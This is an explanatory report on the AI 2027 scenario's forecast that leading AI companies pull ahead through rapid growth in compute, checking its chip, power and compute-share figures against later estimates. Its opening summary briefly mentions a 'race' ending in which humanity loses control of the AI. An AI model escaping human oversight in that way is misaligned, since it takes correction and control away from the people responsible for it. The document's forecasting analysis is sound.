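# AI 2027 and its forecast that leading AI companies pull away from rivals through rapid growth in training compute

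## What AI 2027 says about the leading company and its rivals

*AI 2027* is a forecast about artificial intelligence written as a story. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published it on 3 April 2025 through the AI Futures Project, a research organisation that Kokotajlo founded. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from 2025 until late 2027, when its AI has become better at AI research than any human. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps developing the AI and humanity loses control of it. In the "slowdown" ending, the company goes back to a weaker system that people can monitor, and humans stay in charge. Both endings rest on the claim that the company with the best AI becomes steadily harder to catch, because its stock of chips grows faster than the world's total and it uses them to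 speed up its own research.

AI 2027 calls the leading company OpenBrain, a fictional name used to avoid singling out a real firm. For the same reason, it calls China's leading developer DeepCent, though it describes DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba, among others, as having strong projects. It does not name OpenBrain's American competitors.

### Authors, method and status

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a shorter scenario called "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In it he correctly predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips, training runs costing $100 million and models that reason step by step in text. The team admits that it also got many things wrong. Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a forecasting competition. Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, which advises American policymakers.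 Dean, a computer science student at Harvard, wrote the supplement that contains most of the numbers about chips. Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the team's material to make it readable. He describes himself as a part-time volunteer in *Introducing AI 2027*, his post launching the scenario.

The AI 2027 team wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then kept asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. They discarded the draft and started over many times. For the near years, they extended existing trends in chips, algorithms and test scores. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the race ending first and recommend neither it nor the slowdown ending, which they added to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

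The year in the title of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* has caused some confusion. In a note dated 22 November 2025 on the web edition, the authors explain that 2027 was their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later. The most likely year can come before the median when a forecaster also allows for many slower scenarios, each unlikely by itself. Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do all the coding of an AI company's best engineer faster and more cheaply, was 2030. In July 2025 the team revised its model and moved the median a year and a half later.

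In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland said the aim was to make the scenario as plausible as possible at its chosen level of detail, although vaguer statements are more likely to come true. The overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. A milestone that arrives a year late therefore does limited damage to AI 2027's argument about rivals. The argument would be damaged much more if the leader's advantage failed to compound.

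### The basic terms

Compute means the computing power used to train, test or run AI systems. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. AI 2027 gives GPT-3's training compute as 3 × 10²³ FLOP and GPT-4's as 2 × 10²⁵.

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, measures stocks of AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same processing power. The H100 was the standard chip in 2024 and performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at full speed. A hundred thousand H100s working at 40 per cent of full speed, a typical allowance for large training runs, would complete GPT-4's training in about six days and a run of 10²⁸ FLOP in nearly eight years. The unit does not account for memory speed, which often limits how fast a company can run a finished model, so it is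 a better measure for training than for everyday use. Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, estimates OpenAI's compute at 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025.

Training has two stages. In pre-training, a model gains broad knowledge by learning to predict enormous amounts of text. In post-training, the developer trains it further, mostly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at tasks. Much of a model's skill at reasoning and long tasks comes from post-training. Dean expects this stage to grow from about 40 per cent of the leading company's training compute in 2024 to 60 per cent in 2026 and nearly all of it in 2027.

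Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of AI progress to more compute and about half to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that give more capability for the same compute or the same capability for less. They measure how much AI speeds up AI research with a progress multiplier, which applies only to the algorithmic half. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company using AI makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would make in a week and a half without it. If a company doubles its algorithmic progress while its compute keeps growing at the old rate, its overall progress rises by only half (½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5). Compute also contributes to the algorithmic half, because researchers need chips to run the experiments that test their ideas.

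### The lead, date by date

OpenBrain's models are called Agent-0 to Agent-5, and Safer-1 to Safer-4 in the slowdown ending. The table lists what AI 2027 says about the gap between OpenBrain and its rivals.

| Date in the story | Rival | Position relative to OpenBrain |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Other companies | Three to nine months behind |
| Early 2026 | Several developers | Public models, one of them open-weight (anyone can download and run it), match or beat Agent-0; OpenBrain then releases the stronger Agent-1 |
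| Mid-2026 | DeepCent | About six months behind OpenBrain's best models |
| Late 2026 | Competitors in general | Seem to be catching up until OpenBrain releases Agent-1-mini, ten times cheaper than Agent-1 |
| February 2027 | DeepCent | Has half of OpenBrain's compute, and now a stolen copy of Agent-2 |
| July 2027 | Trailing US companies | Release models approaching the automated coder that OpenBrain had in January |
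| August 2027 | DeepCent | Two months behind; a progress multiplier of 10 against 25; 10% of the world's compute against 20% |
| September–October 2027 | DeepCent | Still two months behind |
| November 2027, race ending | DeepCent | Three months behind |
| 2028, race ending | DeepCent | Its AI is mildly superhuman early in the year; by mid-year OpenBrain's is far beyond the best humans in every field |
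| November 2027, slowdown ending | DeepCent | Closing in, after OpenBrain spends October training a less capable model; OpenBrain's compute share rises from 20% to 50% |
| December 2027, slowdown ending | DeepCent | Level in capability, with a fifth of OpenBrain's compute |
| February 2028, slowdown ending | DeepCent | Falling slowly behind, with a multiplier of 150 against 200 |
| April 2028, slowdown ending | DeepCent | Still close behind as OpenBrain reaches superintelligence |

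In AI 2027, DeepCent is six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026 but only three months behind in November 2027, when the race ending is well under way. DeepCent catches up in large part because of the theft of Agent-2. AI 2027 still clearly treats OpenBrain as further ahead at the end than at the beginning, because it tracks two quantities. The calendar lag is the number of months a rival needs to reach the leader's present level, and the capability gap is how much better the leader's AI is today. When research speeds up, a short lag can mean a large gap. In its summary of the scenario, the AI Futures Project applies this point to the public, saying that people outside the companies are already months behind the best internal systems and that those months will amount to a huge difference once AI does the research.

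The same arithmetic applies to a rival. At a multiplier of 25, two months contain about as much algorithmic progress as unaided researchers would make in four years. But the multiplier compares speeds, and AI 2027 says that an AI-assisted company also reaches diminishing returns and hard limits sooner. If few improvements remain, four years of research may produce less progress than the multiplier suggests.

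The size of a company's lead also depends on whether it is measured from a model's public release or from when the company first had the model internally. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and it was competitive with OpenAI's o1, which had come out the month before. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the true gap was wider than a month, because OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months and so had something comparable to R1 well before the release. Their timeline uses both measures. The early 2026 entry compares public releases, while the July 2027 entry compares other companies' public models with a system that OpenBrain had kept internal.

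AI 2027 says little about OpenBrain's American rivals, so it offers little guidance on how a company like Google or Anthropic would fare against a slightly better-equipped OpenAI. It initially places these rivals three to nine months behind, and its July 2027 entry implies a lag of about six months. After July, they play no further part in the race ending, and in the slowdown ending the government merges them into OpenBrain. DeepCent is the only competitor whose position AI 2027 follows month by month, and that position depends on a theft, a national programme and export controls.

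In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, which contains the scenario's most direct test of what compute is worth, a very large advantage in chips turns into a lead rather gradually. In December 2027, OpenBrain and its Chinese rival DeepCent have AIs of similar ability, but OpenBrain has five times the chips. AI 2027 says that brilliant human researchers could once make up for a shortage of chips, as with DeepSeek's V3 model, but no longer can because AIs do all the research in both countries. Two months later, OpenBrain's multiplier is only a third higher than DeepCent's (200 against 150), even though American cyberattacks are slowing China's progress by 40 per cent.

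### Three meanings of pulling away

A company can pull away from its rivals by using a larger share of the world's chips, by training larger models, or by having more capable AI. AI 2027 treats these differently.

Of the leading company's advantages, AI 2027 forecasts compute share most carefully. Dean projects that the world's stock of AI chips will grow about tenfold, to 100 million H100-equivalents, by December 2027. Over roughly three years, the leading company's share of that stock rises from about 5 per cent to about 20 per cent. Together, the tenfold growth in stock and fourfold growth in share give the forty-fold growth in the company's compute at the centre of the forecast. The stock grows by a factor of 2.25 a year and the share by 1.5, so the company's compute grows by a factor of about 3.4 a year. Dean labels the estimates for both stock and share uncertain but informed.

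The forty-fold growth compares the leader with its own past, but its rivals are buying chips too. Dean expects the two or three largest AI developers to have between 15 and 20 per cent of the world's compute each. In his worked example, which uses OpenAI as the leader only for illustration, OpenAI ends 2027 with 20 per cent and Google's advanced AI work with 16. He adds in a footnote that "the leading AI company" can be read as the top one to three. On these numbers, a small group of developers pulls away from every other user of AI chips, but the case for one of them pulling away from the next is much weaker. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's advantage over DeepCent is two to one in both February and August 2027.

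Dean also forecasts the size of OpenBrain's training runs. He gives Agent-0 a training compute of 10²⁷ FLOP, Agent-1 4 × 10²⁷ and Agent-2 2 × 10²⁸, a twenty-fold rise between the end of Agent-0's training in May 2025 and the end of Agent-2's in March 2027. Growth then slows. Agent-3 and Agent-4 each add 10²⁸ FLOP to the previous total, and OpenBrain puts more of its new chips into research experiments. Dean gives no such figures for rivals, so his forecast can't show whether OpenBrain pulls away from them in training compute. His figures also depend on how a company divides its chips between training and other work, and he describes that division as a best guess rather than an informed forecast.

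AI 2027 largely assumes the leading company's lead in capability. It says its authors "imagine" the other companies three to nine months behind. Its companion studies estimate when the leading company will reach particular milestones and how quickly it will move between them, but they don't make the same estimates for the company in second place. Dean justifies modelling a single leader by arguing that a lead should compound, because better AI automates research and brings in revenue that pays for more compute. He calls this a point of relatively high uncertainty. It is a reasonable hypothesis, and the story shows vividly how it might play out.

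### Firmer ground up to 2026

Kokotajlo and colleagues consider their forecast up to the end of 2026 "substantially more grounded" than what comes after. Until then they mostly extend straight lines on charts of compute, algorithmic improvement and test performance. From early 2027 in their scenario, AI doing AI research speeds up progress beyond those trends, which they say is inherently much harder to predict. Over 2027 OpenBrain's AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything. They call that pace roughly their median guess, and think it could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. By October 2027, they say, forecasting is like guessing the moves of a chess player much better than oneself.

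AI 2027's forecast is firmer through the end of 2026, where it extends straight-line trends, than afterward, where it relies on compounding progress. Most of the growth in training runs comes in the firmer period, along with the first large increases in chips and compute share. But during that period competitors repeatedly catch up and OpenBrain repeatedly edges ahead again, as in ordinary competition. The capability gap widens almost entirely in 2027 and 2028. As of December 2026, a good deal of the straight-line forecast can be checked against the record, but much less of the compounding can.

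The reasoning that connects them has five links:

1. The world's stock of AI chips grows about tenfold by the end of 2027.
2. The leading company's share of those chips grows about fourfold.
3. The company uses them for larger training runs and more experiments.
4. The AI that results speeds up its research more than rivals can speed up theirs.
5. Its lead in capability widens, even if the lag in months stays short.

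## How the forecast reaches ten times more AI chips by the end of 2027

AI 2027's forecast starts with how much computing power the chip industry can produce, which Dean models by multiplying two growth rates. He estimates that each year AI chips provide 1.35 times as much computing power for the same area of silicon, and factories make 1.65 times as much silicon for them. The combined growth rate is 1.35 × 1.65 = 2.23 times a year, which he rounds to 2.25. March 2025 to December 2027 is two and three-quarter years, and 2.25 to the power of 2.75 is 9.3, so 10 million H100-equivalents would become 93 million. Dean's figure of 100 million is slightly higher, partly because he adds some extra efficiency for 2027, when he expects AI to help design chips.

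| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per area of silicon (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Silicon made for AI, in H100-sized chips | 3M | 5.5M | 9M | 16M | 25M |
| Output that year, in H100-equivalents | 2M | 5M | 11M | 25M | 60M |
| World stock at year's end, in H100-equivalents | 4M | 8.5M | 18M | 40M | 100M |
| Power for AI data centres | 5 GW | 9 GW | 15 GW | 29 GW | 62 GW |

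AI 2027 forecasts enough silicon in 2027 for 25 million H100-sized chips. At 2.4 times the H100's performance, these would be equivalent to 60 million H100s, or three-fifths of the total stock at the end of that year. A delay of a few months in 2027 would therefore reduce chip production far more than the same delay in 2025.

Dean takes his estimate that chip performance per unit of area grows 1.35 times a year from Epoch AI's historical trend, and checks it against Nvidia's plans. He expects Rubin, the Nvidia chip he thinks most buyers will be using by 2027, to perform 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, six times as many as the H100. But Rubin uses about 2.4 times as much silicon, so the gain per unit of area is 6 ÷ 2.4 = 2.5 times over three years, or about 1.36 times a year. Dean adjusts for area because a bigger chip uses more of a factory's output, and the model would otherwise count the same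 growth twice.

### Wafers, packaging and memory

The 1.65 figure depends on three inputs. Logic wafers are silicon discs printed with the circuits that do the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips that feed data to those circuits quickly. Advanced packaging joins the two on a shared base. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all leading AI chips and does most of this packaging, and the Korean company SK Hynix is the largest supplier of the memory.

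Dean thinks the supply of wafers is very unlikely to limit AI before the end of 2027. In 2023, AI chips used at most 3 per cent of the capacity of TSMC's two most advanced production lines, which could have made about 70 million H100-sized chips that year. The 25 million chips in his table for 2027 would take about 36 per cent of that capacity, and TSMC was expanding it by roughly 15 per cent a year. AI companies could also get more wafers by outbidding the makers of phones and other processors.

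Packaging and memory have no such reserve, because AI already uses most of both. Suppliers expanded capacity for each about 2.5-fold in 2024, then planned to expand it about 1.6-fold a year. Dean thought those plans were too cautious and assumed that raw capacity would double every year. He then divided by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. Packaging is moving towards three-dimensional designs and memory stacks are rising from 8 layers to 12 and 16, so more units fail and factories have to refit their lines. The result is growth of about 1.65 times a year, close to what the suppliers had planned.

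Dean picked the right bottlenecks. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip component data, the four main American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used about 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025 and 87 per cent of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity, but only about 10 per cent of advanced wafers. Dean's figures imply almost the same wafer share for that year.

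The discount for manufacturing difficulty looks less sound. Without it, output in Dean's model would grow by a factor of 2 × 1.35 = 2.7 a year. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold in 2025, compared with 2.2-fold in Dean's table. The match covers only one year and could be luck, but suppliers seem to have handled the harder manufacturing better than Dean expected.

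The tightest constraint on chip production has also shifted from packaging to memory. The four designers used 98 or 99 per cent of packaging capacity around the turn of 2025, then about 85 per cent for the rest of that year as TSMC expanded. Their share of the world's high-bandwidth memory supply rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 90 per cent in 2025, because newer chips carry more of it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, while Nvidia's B300, which made up most of the company's unit sales by late 2025, has 288. Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (2026) forecasts that memory will make up a still larger share of those costs in 2026, with supply tight and prices rising.

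Packaging capacity could run short again in 2027. Industry estimates collected by Epoch AI put TSMC's capacity at about 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 100,000 at the end of 2026. Average capacity over 2026 would then be about 1.6 times the 2025 average, in line with Dean's forecast. For the average to grow by a factor of 1.65 in 2027, TSMC would need to reach about 180,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, a much larger expansion than in 2026. It would need less capacity if each packaged wafer provided more computing power.

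### Chips sold and chips running

Dean forecast a world stock of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million by then, and that the stock tripled during the year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives 17.1 million. These differences are too small to mean much, because most of the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Epoch AI has also made some large revisions. According to its *Changelog*, in early 2026 it raised its estimate of the computing power of Google's chips by 36 per cent and cut its estimate of the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from 2.5 million to 1.4 million.

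A chip that has been sold may still be in a warehouse, or in a server waiting for a building, cooling and a power connection. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year it said weeks. But Nvidia can record a sale before the data centre's owner receives the chips, for instance when it sells to a company that assembles servers. For these reasons, You gives two estimates of the chips operating at the end of 2025, which are 16 million H100-equivalents if the delay was one quarter and 12 million if it was two.

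The gap is this wide because the stock of chips grows fast. When the stock triples in a year, a three-month delay means that about 24 per cent of all chips ever sold are not yet in service, and a six-month delay raises that to 42 per cent. The same delays would hardly matter in an industry growing by 5 per cent a year.

Chip sales were about six weeks ahead of Dean's forecast, while the number of chips running was up to six months behind it. Sales are the fairer comparison because Dean built his estimates from shipments. But AI 2027's argument depends on the number of chips running, since chips can't train AI until they are installed and switched on.

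There is no full count for 2026 yet, but the growth rates are known. In October 2026, Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In Dean's table, yearly output grows slightly more slowly, at about 2.3-fold. The table below gives Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 and extends them at 2.5-fold a year, from sales of about 4 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter.

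| End of | Dean's forecast | Sold | Running, three-month delay | Running, six-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18M | 20M | 16M | 12M |
| 2026 | 40M | about 50M | about 40M | about 30M |
| 2027 | 100M | about 120M | about 100M | about 80M |

On this trend, Dean's 100 million is a good forecast for running chips if installation takes three months, but too high if it takes six. Sales growth could also slow considerably without the forecast failing on its own terms. Total sales would rise from 50 million at the end of 2026 to 100 million a year later if 2027 sales were about 1.7 times 2026 sales.

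Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth is already slowing, though it isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had recorded no sales of Rubin by the end of July 2026, so the data didn't yet include the chip on which the last year of Dean's forecast largely depends.

Data on Google's chips support the opposite conclusion. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 65 per cent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Because the newer chips are more powerful, the total computing power shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports that Broadcom's chief executive has said the company's AI business could double that year.

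Dean models only supply and assumes that every chip will be sold. So far that has been a safe assumption. Sevilla found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, and by May 2026 the price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30 per cent since the start of the year.

Counting in H100-equivalents also misses some of the growth. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that raw computing power rose 2.6-fold, while the capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data, rose 4.6-fold. Dean's supply forecast may therefore be too modest for the large numbers of AI researchers that OpenBrain runs in 2027, although he switches to a measure based on memory speed when he estimates how many OpenBrain could run.

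### Electricity

Dean expects AI data centres worldwide to need 62 gigawatts of power at the end of 2027. About 50 of those would be in the United States, or about 3.5 per cent of the country's projected generating capacity. Power use grows more slowly than compute in his model because newer chips need less power for the same work, falling from 1.3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent in 2023 to 0.55 in 2027.

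This part of the forecast was too low. Dean forecast 15 gigawatts for the end of 2025, while Stanford HAI puts the capacity of AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts. A later forecast for the scenario *Europe 2031*, which builds on Dean's model, starts from about 30 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026, a level Dean didn't expect until the end of 2026.

Dean was roughly right about the number of chips, so most of the error must lie in his estimate of the power each chip needs. His table implies an average of 0.83 kilowatts per H100-equivalent in 2025. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity for the end of that year, which Epoch AI converts into 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.1 kilowatts each. If Dean's figure for 2027 is too low by the same proportion, 100 million H100-equivalents would need about 83 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that data centres use 60 to 80 per cent of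 their capacity on average, but utilities still have to plan for the peak.

More recent counts also suggest a higher total than Dean's 29 gigawatts for the end of 2026. Epoch AI counts 20.4 gigawatts across 99 large AI sites. In September 2026, its tracker covered 86 sites with about 44 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to its *AI data centers* page. The two counts don't cover exactly the same sites, but together they suggest a world total above 40 gigawatts.

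It is much less certain that the grid can supply another doubling in 2027. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports the International Energy Agency's finding that power generation and grids are barely keeping up with AI data centres. The article counts 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts, so developers are planning on roughly the scale Dean's forecast requires. But it expects demand to take until 2030 to double, while Dean expects AI's power needs to more than double in 2027 alone. The property firm JLL expects data centres of every kind to grow from 103 gigawatts to 200 by 2030, according to EconoTimes' *AI Data-Center Capacity Set to Nearly Double as Grid Limits Tighten* (2026).

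Companies need memory and packaging to make chips, and electricity to run them. If electricity is the tighter limit in 2027, chipmakers could sell the forecast 100 million H100-equivalents on time, but many fewer would be running. The six-month column in the table above would then be more accurate than the three-month one.

### The wafer limit after 2027

Dean expects limits on wafer production to slow growth in chip production after 2027, from 1.65 times a year to about 1.25. By then AI would already use a large part of the most advanced wafers, so further growth would have to come mainly from new factories. If chips kept improving by 1.35 times a year, the computing power made each year would grow about 1.7 times (1.25 × 1.35) instead of 2.25.

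Those factories need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits and are the most complex tools in chipmaking. *Europe 2031* treats these machines as the main constraint and forecasts that growth in AI compute, measured in gigawatts, will slow from about 2.2 times a year now to 1.25 times a year by 2031. It also cites unpublished work by the AI Futures Project as pointing to slower growth through 2030 than Dean projected.

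The limit could arrive somewhat later than Dean supposed. If AI used 10 per cent of advanced wafers in 2025, and its demand grows by a factor of 1.65 a year while capacity grows by a factor of 1.15, its share at the end of 2027 would be only about 20 per cent. But AI companies would reach the limit first on TSMC's 3-nanometre lines, where Rubin moves Nvidia's main chips. By Epoch AI's estimates, only about 1.4 million of the 3.8 million advanced wafers that the world produced in 2025 were 3-nanometre, and Apple alone probably used more of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers than all four AI chip designers combined.

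## How the leading companies' share of the world's chips is meant to grow

Most AI chips belong to companies other than the ones that use them to train the best AI. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle buy chips and rent much of the computing power to OpenAI and Anthropic, which owned very little of the hardware they used at the end of 2025. Dean therefore forecasts separately who will own the world's chips and who will use them, and takes the leading company's compute share from the forecast of users.

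### The forecast of users

Dean estimated from OpenAI's reported costs that the company rented about 250,000 H100s on average during 2024. He put its year-end figure at 460,000 H100-equivalents, about 5 per cent of a world stock of 8.5 million. He assumed that Google and Meta used about 30 per cent of their chips to develop advanced AI and most of the rest to recommend content to their users. The table shows his figures for each company's share of the world's stock. The last column shows each change in share multiplied by the forecast growth in that stock, from 8.5 million to 100 million.

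| User | Share, end of 2024 | Share, end of 2027 | Implied growth in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 20% | 47-fold |
| Google's AI development | 6% | 16% | 31-fold |
| xAI | 2% | 12% | 71-fold |
| Anthropic | 4% | 11% | 32-fold |
| Meta's AI development | 4% | 6% | 18-fold |
| China's AI development | 2% | 12% | 71-fold |
| Other users in the US | 23% | 11% | 6-fold |
| Other users elsewhere | 18% | 11% | 7-fold |

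The remaining chips do other work at Google, Meta and Chinese companies. Dean writes that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, uses every chip it owns, but he gives it 9 per cent of the world's chips in 2027 as an owner and 12 per cent as a user. The lower figure is probably correct, because the shares then add up to about 101 per cent instead of 104.

If the leading company's share grows 1.5-fold a year and the world's stock of chips grows 2.25-fold, the company's own stock grows (1.5 × 2.25)³ = 38-fold over the three years from December 2024, which Dean rounds to 40. The result is sensitive to small changes in these rates. Dean's own starting and finishing shares for OpenAI give 47-fold growth, as in the table, while the 1.4-fold annual growth in share that he uses elsewhere would give 31-fold.

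On these numbers, the five American developers go from using 21 per cent of the world's compute to using 65 per cent. Google starts slightly ahead of OpenAI, but OpenAI finishes with 1.25 times as much compute as Google. That is a small lead at the growth rate in the table, which would bring Google to OpenAI's final level in a little over two months and Anthropic there in about six.

In Dean's forecast, much of the developers' gain on the rest of the world comes from devoting more of the chips they already control to advanced AI. He expects Google's share of the world's chips to fall from 21 to 18 per cent, but he also expects Google to devote 90 per cent of its chips to advanced AI by 2027. Meta raises the portion it devotes to advanced AI from 30 to 80 per cent. China's total share stays about level, while the portion devoted to advanced AI rises to 90 per cent. These three account for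 22 of the 54 percentage points that the six developers in the table gain.

For Google, that assumption looks doubtful. Its finance chief said that around half of its machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025, and the company expected slightly more than half to do so in 2026. The cloud business runs some of Google's own AI for corporate customers, but it also rents chips to outsiders, including Anthropic. Google can't give 90 per cent of its chips to its own AI and also supply much of Anthropic's growth. But it may not need to give that much to reach Dean's forecast of 16 per cent of the world's chips, because it has bought more chips than he expected. If Google keeps the quarter of the world's chips that it owned at the end of 2025, devoting 64 per cent of them to its own AI would be enough.

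### What the companies were using at the end of 2025

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the AI compute operating in the world at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. In September, it published an estimate for each of the five, with a range that it thinks has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true figure. The last two columns below divide these estimates by the number of chips running worldwide, which is 16 million if installation takes three months and 12 million if it takes six.

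| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of 16M | Share of 12M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74M | 1.25M–2.19M | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58M | 1.01M–2.55M | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19M | 0.84M–1.72M | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00M | 0.61M–1.64M | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62M | 0.55M–0.70M | 4% | 5% |
| All five | 6.13M | | 38% | 51% |

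The 51 per cent is slightly too high, since slower installation would also mean fewer chips running at Google and Meta.

The estimate for OpenAI is among the firmest, because OpenAI has disclosed how much electrical capacity its data centres had at the end of each year. In its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia had sold a few months earlier, and calculates how many of those chips the disclosed capacity could power. As a check, Epoch AI also divided the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 by chip rental prices. This gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, within 6 per cent of the first estimate. The main uncertainty is whether OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts covers only computing equipment or also includes cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI sees a 10 per cent chance that it includes overheads,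 which would lower the estimate considerably.

For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. A competitor's estimate is weak evidence, and this one is hard to reconcile with reports that Anthropic spent only 42 per cent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Anthropic may have paid less for its chips, many of which Amazon designed, or added most of them late in the year. A single Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, so a total above a million H100-equivalents is plausible.

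The figures for Google and Meta involve more guesswork. Epoch AI has reasonable estimates of how many chips each company owns, but neither company discloses how many its AI laboratory gets. The researchers thought Google DeepMind's share could be from a third to two-thirds of Google's chips. They call their range for Meta "pretty rough". SpaceXAI's figure has the narrowest range because its parent company, SpaceX, described the data centres in filings for its stock-market listing.

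The definition of use also affects the comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI excludes from OpenAI's total the computing power Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Including it could raise that total by up to 25 per cent. Epoch AI does count the equivalent computing power for Anthropic, because Anthropic pays for it.

OpenAI's compute grew 4.5-fold in 2025 while the world's stock tripled. OpenAI's share of all chips sold therefore grew 1.5-fold, from about 5.8 to 8.7 per cent, the rate Dean forecast. The five developers' combined share rose from about 22 to 31 per cent, in line with a steady climb from 21 to 65 per cent. If OpenAI's compute now grows 3.4-fold a year for two years, it will reach the forecast 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. The AI 2027 team also judged compute growth mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest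 training run, in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

Dean's forecast was less accurate on the gaps between companies. He expected OpenAI's advantage over Anthropic to widen, from 1.25 times Anthropic's compute to 1.8 times. Epoch AI estimates that it narrowed during 2025, from about 1.8 times to 1.5. Part of the error comes from his starting figure for Anthropic, which was 360,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. Epoch AI's estimate is 209,000, with a range that ends just below 300,000. The ranges for Google DeepMind and OpenAI overlap so much that nobody outside the companies can say which had more compute.

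Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in August 2026 that OpenAI had begun the year with 2 gigawatts of compute and Anthropic with slightly less. He expected both to have more than 5 gigawatts by the end of the year. In the same interview, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, he estimated their combined share of newly added compute at about 30 per cent in 2026 and 40 to 50 per cent in 2027.

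Patel expects the world to add 30 gigawatts in 2026 and 50 in 2027, on top of the roughly 30 it had at the start of 2026. On his figures, OpenAI and Anthropic would together go from about 4 gigawatts to 35 out of 110, or 32 per cent. Dean forecasts 31 per cent for the same two companies. The forecasts are close even though the measures differ a little, since Patel counts electricity and the newest chips do more work per watt. However, Dean gives OpenAI nearly twice Anthropic's share, while Patel has them about level at the end of 2026.

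### Who owns the chips, and how many China has

Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated than their use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, mostly from chips it designed itself, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

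Dean expects the leading AI company to start building its own data centres in late 2026 and to own about 6 per cent of the world's chips by the end of 2027. It would be using 20 per cent by then, so it would still rent about 70 per cent of its compute. Some compute suppliers also have AI laboratories that compete with their customers. Google, for example, supplies chips to Anthropic and signed a cloud contract with OpenAI in 2025.

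Dean forecasts that China's AI developers will have 12 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2027. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned slightly more than 5 per cent at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. The figures differ partly because they count different chips. Epoch AI counts only chips that customers in mainland China bought legally. Dean also counts smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies use abroad, and he assumes that China uses about half of the chips owned outside both China and the United States, many of them in Malaysia and Singapore. The closest match in his forecast to Epoch AI's measure is the share owned by China's four largest internet companies. He expects it to slip from 9 to 8 per cent, which is still well above Epoch AI's figure for all Chinese companies combined.

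Smuggling probably doesn't make up the difference. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the researchers Grunewald and Fist that smugglers brought more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips into China in 2024. A hundred thousand chips would be at most 1.5 per cent of the world's stock that year. Chips rented abroad could matter more, but Epoch AI doesn't count them.

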